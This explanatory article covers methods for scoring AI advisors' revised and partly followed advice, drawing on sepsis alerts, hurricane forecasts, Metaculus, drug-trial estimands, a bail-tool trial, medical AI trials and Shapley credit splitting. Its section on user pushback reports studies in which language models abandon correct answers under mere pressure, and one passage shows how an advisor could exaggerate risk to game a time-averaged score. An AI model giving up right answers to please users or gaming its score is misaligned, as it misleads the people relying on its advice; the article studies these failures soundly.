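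Responding to the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals with different workflows had published better results, including 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Both sets of findings could be right, because an alert that repeats one doctor's suspicion might still make a nurse or another doctor act faster. But Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which the model didn't lead to earlier antibiotics.

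More recent evidence is mixed. A review by Northwell Health researchers, which TechTarget describes, covered studies published up to August 2025 and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the Epic sepsis model. Such an average can combine studies with different cutoffs, so 0.65 is hard to compare with any one row of the table.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports better outcomes after clinicians at one healthcare system began to see the model's scores in August 2024. Among 14,254 hospital encounters over the next four months, 1.21% of patients died, compared with the 1.82% the researchers expected without the model, a difference of about 87 deaths. The researchers didn't randomize patients, and sepsis was less common in the later period, so the result depends on how well their estimate of expected deaths adjusted for such changes. The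 study is evidence that the system may have helped patients, but it doesn't show that the scores rose before doctors suspected sepsis, which is what a record of early warnings is supposed to measure.

### Hurricane forecasts at fixed lead times

Hurricane forecasters revise their advice often, and they avoid choosing one version by scoring each forecast separately according to how far ahead it was made. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* explains the rules for the official US forecasts. Every six hours, the center forecasts a storm's position and wind speed 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours ahead. After the season, it compares each forecast with the "best track", its reconstruction, from all the available data, of what the storm did. The track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions at the same time.

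Suppose a hurricane reaches the coast at noon on Friday. The center will have forecast its noon position on the previous Sunday, 120 hours ahead, and again at each shorter lead time. If Sunday's forecast was off by 200 miles and Thursday's by 30, the 200 miles goes into the average error for 120-hour forecasts and the 30 miles into the average for 24-hour forecasts. Sunday's error still counts even though Thursday's forecast was better. A town that needs three days to evacuate can look up how accurate the center usually is three days ahead.

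Separating lead times also makes comparisons between forecasters fairer. Suppose two forecasters both have an average error of 30 miles at 24 hours and 200 miles at 120 hours. One issues 80% of its forecasts at the shorter lead time, and the other issues half at each. Their overall average errors are 64 and 115 miles, although they are equally accurate at each lead time. Some storms are also harder to predict than others, so the center usually runs a simple baseline model on the same cases when it compares different storms or years.

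Even a fixed lead time needs a rule for when it starts. The center counts from the start of the forecast cycle, but the public gets the forecast three hours later, so a "24-hour" forecast gives people only 21 hours' notice. Before 1967, the center counted from the release time. The same question would arise for an AI advisor that takes a week to analyze a supplier's accounts, but the gap would be a week rather than three hours.

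The National Hurricane Center sometimes issues a special advisory between the regular ones. If it has both a regular and a special forecast for the same starting time, it scores the regular one. Until 2005, special forecasts overwrote the originals in its database, but it now keeps both. The center also publishes the errors of individual forecasts back to 1970, so outsiders can calculate their own averages.

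The center scores a forecast only if the system was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the center made the forecast and at the time the forecast was for. If the center predicts a hurricane's position five days ahead and the storm has dissipated by then, the forecast is left out of the averages, much like conditional advice whose condition was not met.

A company could score an AI advisor at fixed lead times by asking it the same question about every supplier 90, 60 and 30 days before a delivery is due. This works best when the outcome has a known date and the company asks on schedule. If users ask only when they are worried, the 30-day entries may cover more troubled suppliers than the 90-day entries, and the advisor could seem to get worse as the delivery approaches.

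### Averaging over time

Metaculus combines all versions of a forecast into one score. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, each prediction counts in proportion to how long it stood. The platform's Baseline score for a yes-or-no question is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect forecast. For a probability $p$ on the outcome that happened, this means

$$\text{Baseline score} = 100 \times (1 + \log_2 p).$$

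In the platform's example, a question is open for five days and the answer is yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on day 1, then forecasts 40% on day 2, 70% on day 3 and 80% on day 5. The daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, for an average of 27. The 70% forecast counts twice because it remained in effect on day 4.

The bankruptcy forecast would score about −57 under this system, because the 30% forecast scores −74 a day for 90 days and the 95% forecast scores 93 a day for 10. An advisor that reached 95% on day 10 and stayed there would score about 76. The rule therefore rewards spotting problems early and penalizes delaying an update after noticing new evidence.

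Averaging over time can create a bad incentive if events can end a question early. Suppose a supplier has a 20% chance of going bankrupt at the end of this month and, if it survives, a 20% chance at the end of next month. The chance that it goes bankrupt by then is $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$. If the company averages only over the months before the question ends, the first month's forecast gets full weight when the supplier fails early and half weight otherwise. The forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss is then

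$$\frac{0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.16}{0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.16 + 0.5 \times 0.64} \approx 47\%.$$

The advisor would do best by exaggerating the risk, because its first forecast counts more when the supplier fails early. Metaculus prevents this by dividing by the originally scheduled length and giving the remaining days a score of 0. Each day then has the same weight whatever happens, and the advisor again does best by reporting its honest forecast of 36%.

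Time averages are less useful to someone who makes a single decision. If the company needs an answer on day 60, the AI's forecasts on days 61 to 100 are irrelevant to it, yet they make up 40% of the score. For such cases, Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at one specified moment. A company could do the same by fixing its decision date in advance.

### When a user pushes back

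Chatbots often revise their advice because a user questions it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which asking "are you sure?" made ten language models change 46% of their answers on average. Whether such changes help depends on how many wrong answers the model fixes and how many right answers it abandons.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. They then challenged each answer with "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another. The table shows how many answers were right and, in parentheses, how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong.

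| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (7 fixed, 2 lost) | 166 (11 fixed, 14 lost) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (6 fixed, 72 lost) | 114 (11 fixed, 30 lost) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (10 fixed, 9 lost) | 49 (11 fixed, 93 lost) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (12 fixed, 6 lost) | 77 (18 fixed, 14 lost) |

GPT-5.2 is far ahead of Llama 4 Scout on first answers but behind it on last answers, given after the model is asked "Are you sure?" Of the GPT-5.2 answers that changed between right and wrong in that test, only 8% went from wrong to right. A buyer comparing these two models would reach opposite conclusions depending on whether the record contained first or last answers.

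Saadat and Nemzer give a model 2 points when its first and last answers are both right, 1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is. The rescaled total equals the average of the model's accuracy on first answers and its accuracy on last answers. A model that corrects a mistake therefore gets the same credit as one that abandons a right answer, although only the first leaves the user with the right answer.

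Some of the harm may come from not letting models think before they answer again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the maximum length of their replies. On one set of questions, Qwen3-4B fixed 12.3% of its wrong answers with a limit of 96 tokens (short pieces of text) and 43.2% with a limit of 1,024. The share of right answers it abandoned rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%. With the higher limit, the challenge raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 71.7%.

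Lee also gives a formula for when a challenge helps. If $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $c$ the share of wrong answers fixed and $k$ the share of right answers abandoned, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)c - ak.$$

The change is positive when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$, which is 76% for Qwen3-4B with long replies. A model that was right 85% of the time would lose about 5 percentage points if it fixed wrong answers and abandoned right ones at the same rates. Routine challenges are therefore more likely to lower the accuracy of good advisors, unless those advisors are better at recognizing which of their answers are right.

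Other experiments give conflicting results on whether a challenge with no new information corrects wrong answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges made models abandon right answers but didn't correct wrong ones. By contrast, *PARROT* (2025) describes an experiment on mathematics and medical questions in which most changes under rebuttal were from wrong to right. Reply length and question type may explain some of the difference. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked models to review their own answers without any pressure from a user. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 17.9% of all answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, it changed 12.75% from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

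### New evidence or pressure

The purchasing manager's AI advisor revised its advice after it received the supplier's latest accounts. An advisor should be able to correct itself when it gets new evidence. If the manager had only written "I disagree, are you sure?", the AI would have had no new information about the supplier. Someone reading a record of only the two answers can't tell which of these happened.

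*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four small open models changed their answers under pressure and, separately, in response to evidence. To apply pressure, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. To provide evidence, the user supplied a reference note. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when given evidence. Qwen3-8B abandoned only 17.1% of its right answers and corrected 53.7% of its wrong ones, so it was much better at distinguishing evidence from pressure.

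Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to good evidence. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, and on one set of fact-checking questions the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell by 32.9 percentage points. But the share of wrong answers it corrected when given evidence also fell, by about 50 points. So if a vendor advertises that its advisor rarely changes its answers, that might be a fault.

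Evidence and pressure often arrive together, as when a manager's boss dislikes a supplier and sends a bad audit report. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separates their effects by testing a model with neither, with each alone and with both. Suppose an AI gives a supplier a 60% chance of performing well with neither, 35% with only the audit report, 50% with only the boss's opinion and 30% with both. Adding the report lowers the forecast by 25 points without the boss's opinion and by 20 with it, an average of 22.5. Adding the opinion lowers it by 10 points without the report and by 5 with it, an average of 7.5. The company could run this test on a sample of cases before relying on the advisor's revisions, though not on a single past conversation.

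A wrong argument can also look like evidence. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by giving them a plausible argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate by 7.1 percentage points on average.

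Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven newer models and compared each challenged conversation with the same conversation without the challenge. The comparison matters because models sometimes change their answers when simply asked again. On arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pressure by redoing the calculation, and when it did, it usually reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often switched without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting changed answers alone would not show this difference.

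The user's knowledge can also make the last version more accurate. Suppose users challenge Qwen3-4B only when they already know its answer is wrong. At Lee's rates for long replies, its accuracy on last answers would be $66\% + 34\% \times 43.2\% \approx 81\%$, compared with 72% if they challenged every answer. The extra 9 points come from the users, who found the mistakes. As with the sepsis model, the AI looks better because its final output reflects what a person already suspected.

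A company can reduce this problem by recording what prompted each revision. If the AI received new evidence, the company can record both versions, each as a judgment on the information available at the time. If the user only expressed doubt, the first version is the fairer measure of the AI's own advice. If the company routinely challenges every answer, the last version is appropriate, because users then benefit when the AI corrects a wrong answer and are harmed when it abandons a right one.

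### The 15 revised cases

In the example log, the AI's first answer was right in 6 of the 15 revised cases and its final answer was right in 12. Suppose it never abandoned a right answer, which means it corrected six wrong ones, and that four of those corrections came after the company had acted. The table adds the revised cases to the 40 firm answers, 28 of which were right.

| Rule for revised advice | Right among revised entries | Right among all entries | Accuracy |
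|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First version | 6 of 15 | 34 of 55 | 62% |
| Version in force when the company acted | 8 of 15 | 36 of 55 | 65% |
| Each version as a separate entry | 18 of 30 | 46 of 70 | 66% |
| Leave revised cases out | none | 28 of 40 | 70% |
| Last version | 12 of 15 | 40 of 55 | 73% |

Scoring the AI's last version instead of its first changes its accuracy by 11 percentage points, although the two versions differ in only 15 of the 100 consultations. In those 15, the AI is right 40% of the time under one rule and 80% under the other.

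The totals of 6 and 12 don't show how reliable the revisions were. The AI could have corrected six wrong answers and kept all its right ones, or corrected all nine wrong answers and abandoned three right ones. A manager who sees the AI reverse a recommendation needs to know which happened, because in the second case a quarter of the reversals made the advice worse. If a vendor counted a case as right whenever either version was right, the AI would score 15 out of 15 in the second case.

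For the company's purchasing decisions, scoring the version in force when it acted is the best of these rules, because the company could not use the four late corrections. The first version is more relevant to a manager who must act on the AI's answer immediately. The last version would be a fair measure only if the company always waited for the AI to finish revising, which would have meant delaying at least four decisions in this log.

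## Sharing credit between the advisor and the person who decides

Suppose a purchasing manager receives 100 recommendations from an AI advisor, each to sign with a supplier or to decline. She follows 60 of them, and 54 of those are right. She overrides the other 40, of which 16 would have been right. The AI's vendor can truthfully report that 90% of the advice she followed was right, but only 70% of all the AI's advice was right.

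The difference is due to the manager, who is good at spotting bad advice. She followed 54 of the 70 right recommendations (77%) but only 6 of the 30 wrong ones (20%). The accuracy of followed advice is

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{followed}) = P(\text{right}) \times \frac{P(\text{followed}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{followed})} = 0.70 \times \frac{0.771}{0.60} = 0.90.$$

If she had picked 60 recommendations at random, about 42 of them, or 70%, would have been right. The same advisor can therefore have a better record with one client than with another, and a vendor with discerning clients will look best. But an expert who follows the AI only on questions he finds difficult may follow it mostly where it is least reliable, and a record based on those cases would make it look worse than it is.

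Because the company can see how every supplier performed, it knows that 16 of the 40 overridden recommendations were right. Without that information, it would know only that the AI's accuracy was between 54%, if all 40 were wrong, and 94%, if all 40 were right. The GIPS rules for investment firms avoid this problem by excluding advisory-only assets from a firm's record.

Neither 90% nor 70% measures how much the AI helped. When the manager overrides a recommendation, she is right whenever the AI is wrong, so she was right in 24 of the 40 cases where she overrode it and in 78 of the 100 overall. Suppose that without the AI she would have made the same 24 right decisions, and 51 in the other 60 cases. She would then have been right in 75 cases, so the AI's advice improved her results by 3 percentage points.

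### Intention-to-treat analysis

Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients stop taking the drug, skip doses or add other medicines. Under the intention-to-treat principle, researchers analyse all patients in their randomly assigned groups, whatever treatment the patients went on to receive, rather than only those who took the drug as prescribed. Researchers also keep following patients who stop treatment.

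A case in *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies* (Fleming, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Three quarters of the patients in a trial are vigorous and one quarter frail, but doctors can't easily tell them apart at the start. The drug does nothing for the vigorous patients and harms the frail ones, who soon stop taking it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of vigorous patients and 40% of frail patients do well without the drug, and that the drug lowers the figure for frail patients to 20%. In the control group, 70% of patients do well. Among patients who keep taking the drug, 80% do well, so the drug appears to help. Among all patients assigned to the drug, only 65% do well, which reveals the harm. Randomisation made the two groups alike at the start, but excluding the patients who stopped taking the drug makes them different.

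A company could test an AI advisor in the same way, by giving managers its advice in a random half of cases and comparing all the decisions in that half with all those in the other. If managers ignored the AI whenever its advice was poor, the comparison would still include those cases.

### Five questions about advice that people don't follow

People sometimes have questions that intention-to-treat analysis doesn't answer. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020), the European text of an international guideline for drug trials, describes five strategies for dealing with "intercurrent events". These are events after the start of treatment that affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. Examples are stopping the drug and death. For an advisor, comparable events occur when the decision-maker ignores the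 advice, alters it or replaces it with someone else's.

*A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* illustrates several of the strategies with a trial of a pain treatment in which some patients take a prohibited extra painkiller. The treatment policy strategy uses their pain scores as they are. A hypothetical strategy estimates what the scores would have been without the extra painkiller. A composite strategy counts taking it as part of the result, for instance by giving those patients the worst score.

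The table translates all five strategies into questions about the purchasing manager's advisor.

| Strategy | Question about the advice | Result in the 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How often does the manager decide correctly when she has the AI's advice, whatever she does with it? | 78% |
| Hypothetical | How often would she decide correctly if she followed every recommendation? | 70% |
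| Composite | How often does she follow the advice and get a good result, if ignoring it counts as failure? | 54% |
| While on treatment | How well do things go until she departs from the advice? | Needs results over time |
| Principal stratum | How often does she decide correctly in the kind of case where she would follow the advice? | 90% |

The AI looks helpful or harmful depending on which of these figures is compared with the manager's unaided decisions. Having its advice raises her accuracy from 75% to 78%, but following all of it would lower it to 70%. In the 60 cases where she follows the advice, it raises her accuracy from 85% (51 of 60) to 90%.

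That last comparison is hard to make in practice. A company that gives advice to one group of managers and none to another can see which recommendations the first group followed, but not which ones the second group would have followed. If it compares the followed cases (90%) with all the unaided decisions (75%), it credits the AI with 15 percentage points when the true effect in those cases is 5. The addendum warns against this substitution because the patients who would have a certain response to the treatment, called a principal stratum, may differ from the patients who actually have that response in each group of a trial.

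The while-on-treatment strategy suits advice that people follow for a time. Suppose the manager signs a one-year contract on the AI's advice, then replaces the supplier after four months against its later advice. The record would include only the deliveries from those four months. But if she switched because she saw trouble coming, the record would stop just before the failure. Fleming and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a trial of the diabetes drug exenatide. In the 30 days after stopping their assigned treatment, patients had major heart problems at roughly 5 to 10 times the rate of patients who continued.

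The addendum allows different strategies for different events, and the choice can depend on why the event happened. If the manager hired a consultant because the AI's answer was too vague to use, the company could count the case as a failure of the AI. If she hired one because company policy requires a second opinion on large contracts, it would make more sense to use the result as it is.

### The objection to leaving patients out

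Fleming and colleagues, three of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, argue that many trials now misuse the addendum. They object to using the hypothetical, while-on-treatment and principal stratum strategies for a trial's main analysis, because these usually exclude information from randomised patients because of what happened to them after randomisation. The difference between the groups may then reflect which patients remain. Statisticians can try to correct for this, but only by making strong assumptions that they can't test with the data.

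They prefer the treatment policy strategy, combined with a composite for events, such as death, that are themselves bad outcomes. But they wouldn't count stopping treatment as a failure, since a patient can benefit from a drug after stopping it, and a drug that is merely easier to keep taking would look more effective. Similarly, a composite that counts every override as a failure rewards an advisor for being persuasive. If the manager had followed all 40 recommendations she overrode, the AI's composite score would have risen from 54% to 70%, even though her decisions would have been worse.

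According to the addendum, the other strategies are useful because the intention-to-treat effect isn't always the one that matters most for a decision. A company that wants to let an AI sign contracts by itself needs to know how the AI's recommendations would turn out if nobody overrode them. Fleming and colleagues accept such hypothetical questions when the imagined conditions could arise and researchers can estimate the answer reliably.

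A scorer can grade a rain forecast that nobody followed, but if a patient stops taking a drug, there is no direct evidence of what would have happened had she continued. Advice that isn't followed is therefore hardest to grade when the decision changes the outcome or hides it.

Researchers often don't say which question they are answering. *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, a systematic review, found at least one intercurrent event in 242 trials, 95% of those it examined. The reviewers could work out how researchers had handled these events in only 125 trials, and just 4 of those named a strategy. Researchers used a treatment policy strategy for all relevant events in 96 of the 125.

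### What a judge would have done anyway

The Dane County bail trial shows that agreement with an advisor can mean little. The tool in the trial, the Public Safety Assessment, uses an arrestee's age and nine factors from their criminal history to score their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation, which Ben-Michael and colleagues showed to the same judge in some cases and hid in others.

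The judge agreed with 75.5% of the tool's recommendations when they were shown and 69.9% when they were hidden, so showing them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. A vendor could overstate the tool's influence by describing the 75.5% as judges following the tool three times out of four.

Much of the agreement between the judge and the tool would arise even if their choices were unrelated. In the cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, the judge set cash bail in 25% and the tool recommended it in 36%. Independent random choices at those rates would agree about 57% of the time, mostly because both would usually be for release.

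The recommendation changed some decisions. When the tool recommended bail, the judge set it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. When the tool recommended release, the judge released the person in 85% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 89% after seeing it. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the judge set bail about as often with the tool as without it, though for somewhat different people.

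### Measuring accuracy when outcomes are missing

To find out whether these changes improved the judge's decisions, the researchers had to account for the unseen outcomes of arrestees who received cash bail. They could observe false negatives, where the judge released someone who then committed a crime, but not false positives, where the judge set bail for someone who would have behaved well.

Randomisation offers a way around this. It makes the two groups alike on average, so the same proportion of each, $B$ out of every 100 people, would behave well if released. If the judge releases 60 of them without the tool and 63 with it, there are $B-60$ false positives in the first group and $B-63$ in the second. Nobody knows $B$, but it cancels out when we subtract, leaving 3 fewer false positives with the tool. If the number of people who were released and misbehaved also falls from 15 to 14, the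 tool has prevented 4 errors per 100 cases.

The method requires that the recommendation affect an arrestee's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which is why the arrestees didn't know whether the judge had seen it. It also requires that a recommendation in one case not affect the judge's decisions in others. To make this more plausible, the researchers used only first arrests within the study. The comparison between cases with and without a recommendation would still be less clear if a judge learned the tool's approach and applied it to both.

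Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's accuracy for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, and their estimates were fairly precise. The advice therefore changed some decisions without measurably improving them, which neither the 75.5% agreement rate nor the tool's own accuracy could have shown.

The researchers also compared the judge with the tool acting alone. Since the tool never decided a case, they could only calculate a range for the difference. When the judge set bail and the tool also recommended it, the missing outcome affects both equally, so it cancels out. The uncertainty comes from cases where the judge set bail and the tool recommended release. There were 89 of these when the judge couldn't see the recommendation, and in each one either the judge or the tool was wrong, but nobody can tell which.

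Even with this uncertainty, the tool alone would have set bail unnecessarily more often than the judge. Its overall error rate was also significantly higher for new violent crime. Whether the tool is worse depends on how bad each kind of error is relative to the other. For missed court dates, the analysis favours the judge if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who doesn't appear. For violent crime, the figure is 0.35. The tool alone was not clearly preferable at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

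These results come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. Their definition of a correct decision also ignores whether bail would prevent a crime, so setting bail counts as correct even when the person would commit one with or without bail.

### Medical trials of doctors with AI

Some of the best evidence for AI advisors comes from trials that measure the human and the AI together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them find suspicious areas.

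The AI-supported process detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, and the standard process detected 73.8%. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The trial avoids much of the missing-outcome problem because a cancer that the radiologists miss is usually found later. The researchers counted "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

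The trial supports a claim about the whole process compared with the process it would replace. The 80.5% detection rate can't be credited to the AI alone, because radiologists still read the scans. The trial also can't separate the benefit of assigning scans to one or two readers from the benefit of marking suspicious areas.

Even that claim depends on what counts as a missed cancer. The published percentages imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. The number of interval cancers was only 0.2 per 1,000 lower with AI support. If only that number had changed, the detection rate would have risen from about 74% to 76%, so most of the increase comes from finding additional cancers. Some of these would probably have appeared after the two-year period, and others might never have caused harm, so the higher detection rate doesn't show how many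 women benefited.

In Kenya, the clinic network Penda Health tested AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and flags possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the first study of the tool. OpenAI, which took part in the study, reports that across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

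In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, to work with or without the tool. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not.

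After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though the data are consistent with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw result was in the opposite direction, possibly in part because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the AI group but 9% in the control group. The adjusted estimate amounts to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

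Experts rated the officers' records more highly when the officers had the tool. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher. This fits the fall in errors in the first study, but experts' ratings are weaker evidence than a patient's recovery. The tool comments on the same notes that the experts read, so it may improve how officers describe the care more than the care itself.

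### Good advice that clinicians only partly follow

The Penda trial also shows that people often follow advice only in part. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had issued a red alert, its most serious warning. They rated 92% of its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

A record of followed advice could therefore include either 195 or 768 of these cases, depending on whether partly following the advice counts. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 195 cases of full compliance, the officers departed from the advice without good reason in at least 521 of the other 805.

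This helps explain how mostly sound advice can have little measurable effect on patients. A clinic considering the tool needs to know how staff like its own will use it, and Agweyu and colleagues deliberately tested it under ordinary conditions, without any pressure on officers to comply. OpenAI or Penda could argue, perhaps correctly, that the trial understates what the tool would achieve if officers followed it, but that addresses the hypothetical question rather than the clinic's.

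But the analysis they call intention-to-treat left out some patients. They excluded 306 patients whom officers from both groups had seen, because they belonged to neither. They excluded another 254 from the main analysis because several officers from the same group had treated them. If officers call in a colleague for their hardest cases, these exclusions remove patients for whom the advice may matter most.

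### Dividing a joint gain

Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, examined an infant while using AI Consult. Through her stethoscope she heard a sound that suggested a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri credits the tool and says she would have missed the defect on any other day, but she recognised the sound and made the referral herself. If neither she nor the tool would have found the defect alone, there is no obvious way to split the credit.

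Investment firms have a standard method for a similar problem. In the 1980s, Gary Brinson and colleagues split a portfolio's return relative to a benchmark into the effect of how much money went into each type of asset and the effect of which investments the manager chose within each type. The same split could apply when an AI advisor decides how much of a fund to put in stocks and a human picks the stocks.

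| | Benchmark | Fund |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share in stocks | 50% | 80% |
| Return on stocks | 10% | 15% |
| Return on cash | 0% | 0% |
| Total return | 5% | 12% |

The fund beat its benchmark by 7 percentage points, which Brinson's method divides into three parts:

$$\underbrace{0.3 \times 10\%}_{\text{allocation: } 3} + \underbrace{0.5 \times 5\%}_{\text{selection: } 2.5} + \underbrace{0.3 \times 5\%}_{\text{interaction: } 1.5} = 7\%.$$

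The AI's decision to hold more stocks would have earned 3 points if the fund had held ordinary stocks. The human's choice of stocks would have earned 2.5 points if the fund had kept the benchmark's 50% share in stocks. The remaining 1.5 points, called the interaction term, exist only because the fund put extra money into stocks that did unusually well.

Analysts often add the interaction to selection, which would credit the human with 4 points and the AI with 3. Adding it to allocation instead would give the AI 4.5 and the human 2.5. The AI's vendor and the human's employer could each use the same fund results to claim the larger contribution. Showing the interaction separately is clearer, though it leaves part of the gain unassigned.

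### A Shapley split

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides all of a joint gain among the participants. To calculate it, we imagine the participants joining one at a time, credit each with the improvement they bring when they join, and average over every possible order. Suppose random choices are right 50% of the time, the human alone 60%, the AI alone 70% and the two together 85%.

| Order | Human's credit | AI's credit |
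|---|---:|---:|
| Human first, then AI | 60 − 50 = 10 | 85 − 60 = 25 |
| AI first, then human | 85 − 70 = 15 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| Average | 12.5 | 22.5 |

The human alone adds 10 points over chance, and the AI alone adds 20. Together they add 35, and the Shapley value splits the extra 5 points equally between them, so their credits add up to the full gain.

This split depends on the choice of baseline, even though it looks objective. If 65% of suppliers perform well, a company could be right 65% of the time by always signing, and it might use that rate as its baseline instead of chance.

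| Baseline | Human's credit | AI's credit | AI's share of the gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always wrong (0%) | 37.5 | 47.5 | 56% |
| Random choice (50%) | 12.5 | 22.5 | 64% |
| Always sign (65%) | 5 | 15 | 75% |

The AI always gets 10 points more credit than the human, because it is 10 points more accurate when each works alone. As the baseline rises, the total gain shrinks, so those 10 points become a larger part of it. A vendor that wants to claim most of the credit therefore has a reason to choose a high baseline.

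A positive Shapley value also doesn't mean that a participant is worth keeping. If the human and the AI together were right only 68% of the time, the human would still get 4 points of credit over chance, the average of 10 points for joining first and −2 for joining second. But the company would do better to let the AI decide alone.

### What the advisor adds to a particular person

A company that already employs the human usually needs only one line of the Shapley calculation, the AI's 25-point contribution when the human is already there. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the marginal value of an AI's information as

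$$v(A \mid H) = v(A,H) - v(H),$$

where $v(H)$ is how much the human's information could reduce losses compared with having no information, and $v(A,H)$ is how much the human's and the AI's could do so together. Both assume that the decision-maker uses the information perfectly. The marginal value can be larger than the AI's value alone, or close to zero if the AI only repeats what the human already knows.

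People don't use advice perfectly, so Amin and colleagues subtract a "behavioral penalty" from the value of the AI's information to get the actual benefit. Suppose a perfect decision-maker with the same information would be right 90% of the time instead of 85%. The AI's information would then be worth 30 points, the penalty would be 5, and the company would gain 25. The formula doesn't determine whether to blame those 5 points on the human for misusing the advice or on the AI for giving it unclearly.

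The paper focuses on one cause of the penalty. People treat an AI's recommendation as independent evidence when it relies on facts they have already considered. For example, a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a test result raises that to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. An AI given only the same test result also reports 80%. If the doctor counts this accurate report as new evidence, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, and the doctor becomes overconfident.

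Wolczynski and colleagues argue that an advisor's value should also account for the time an expert spends considering advice that contradicts their own judgement. If the purchasing manager spent 15 minutes on each of the 40 recommendations she overrode, she spent 10 hours on advice that didn't change her decisions, while she made 3 more right decisions overall with the AI's help.

All these calculations need the accuracy of the human alone and of the human and AI together on comparable cases. A Shapley split also needs the accuracy of the AI alone. The Swedish trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, and the Dane County trial could only put bounds on how accurate the tool would have been on its own.

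### When a score becomes a decision

European law has had to decide when an advisor is responsible for what others do with its advice. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* summarises a case in which a consumer in Germany failed to get credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit information agency. The consumer asked SCHUFA to explain how it had reached the score and to erase data. A German court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

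The answer matters because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that any harm came from the independent decision of the company using the score. If the court had agreed, SCHUFA could have said it only gave advice, and a lender could have said its own staff made the decision.

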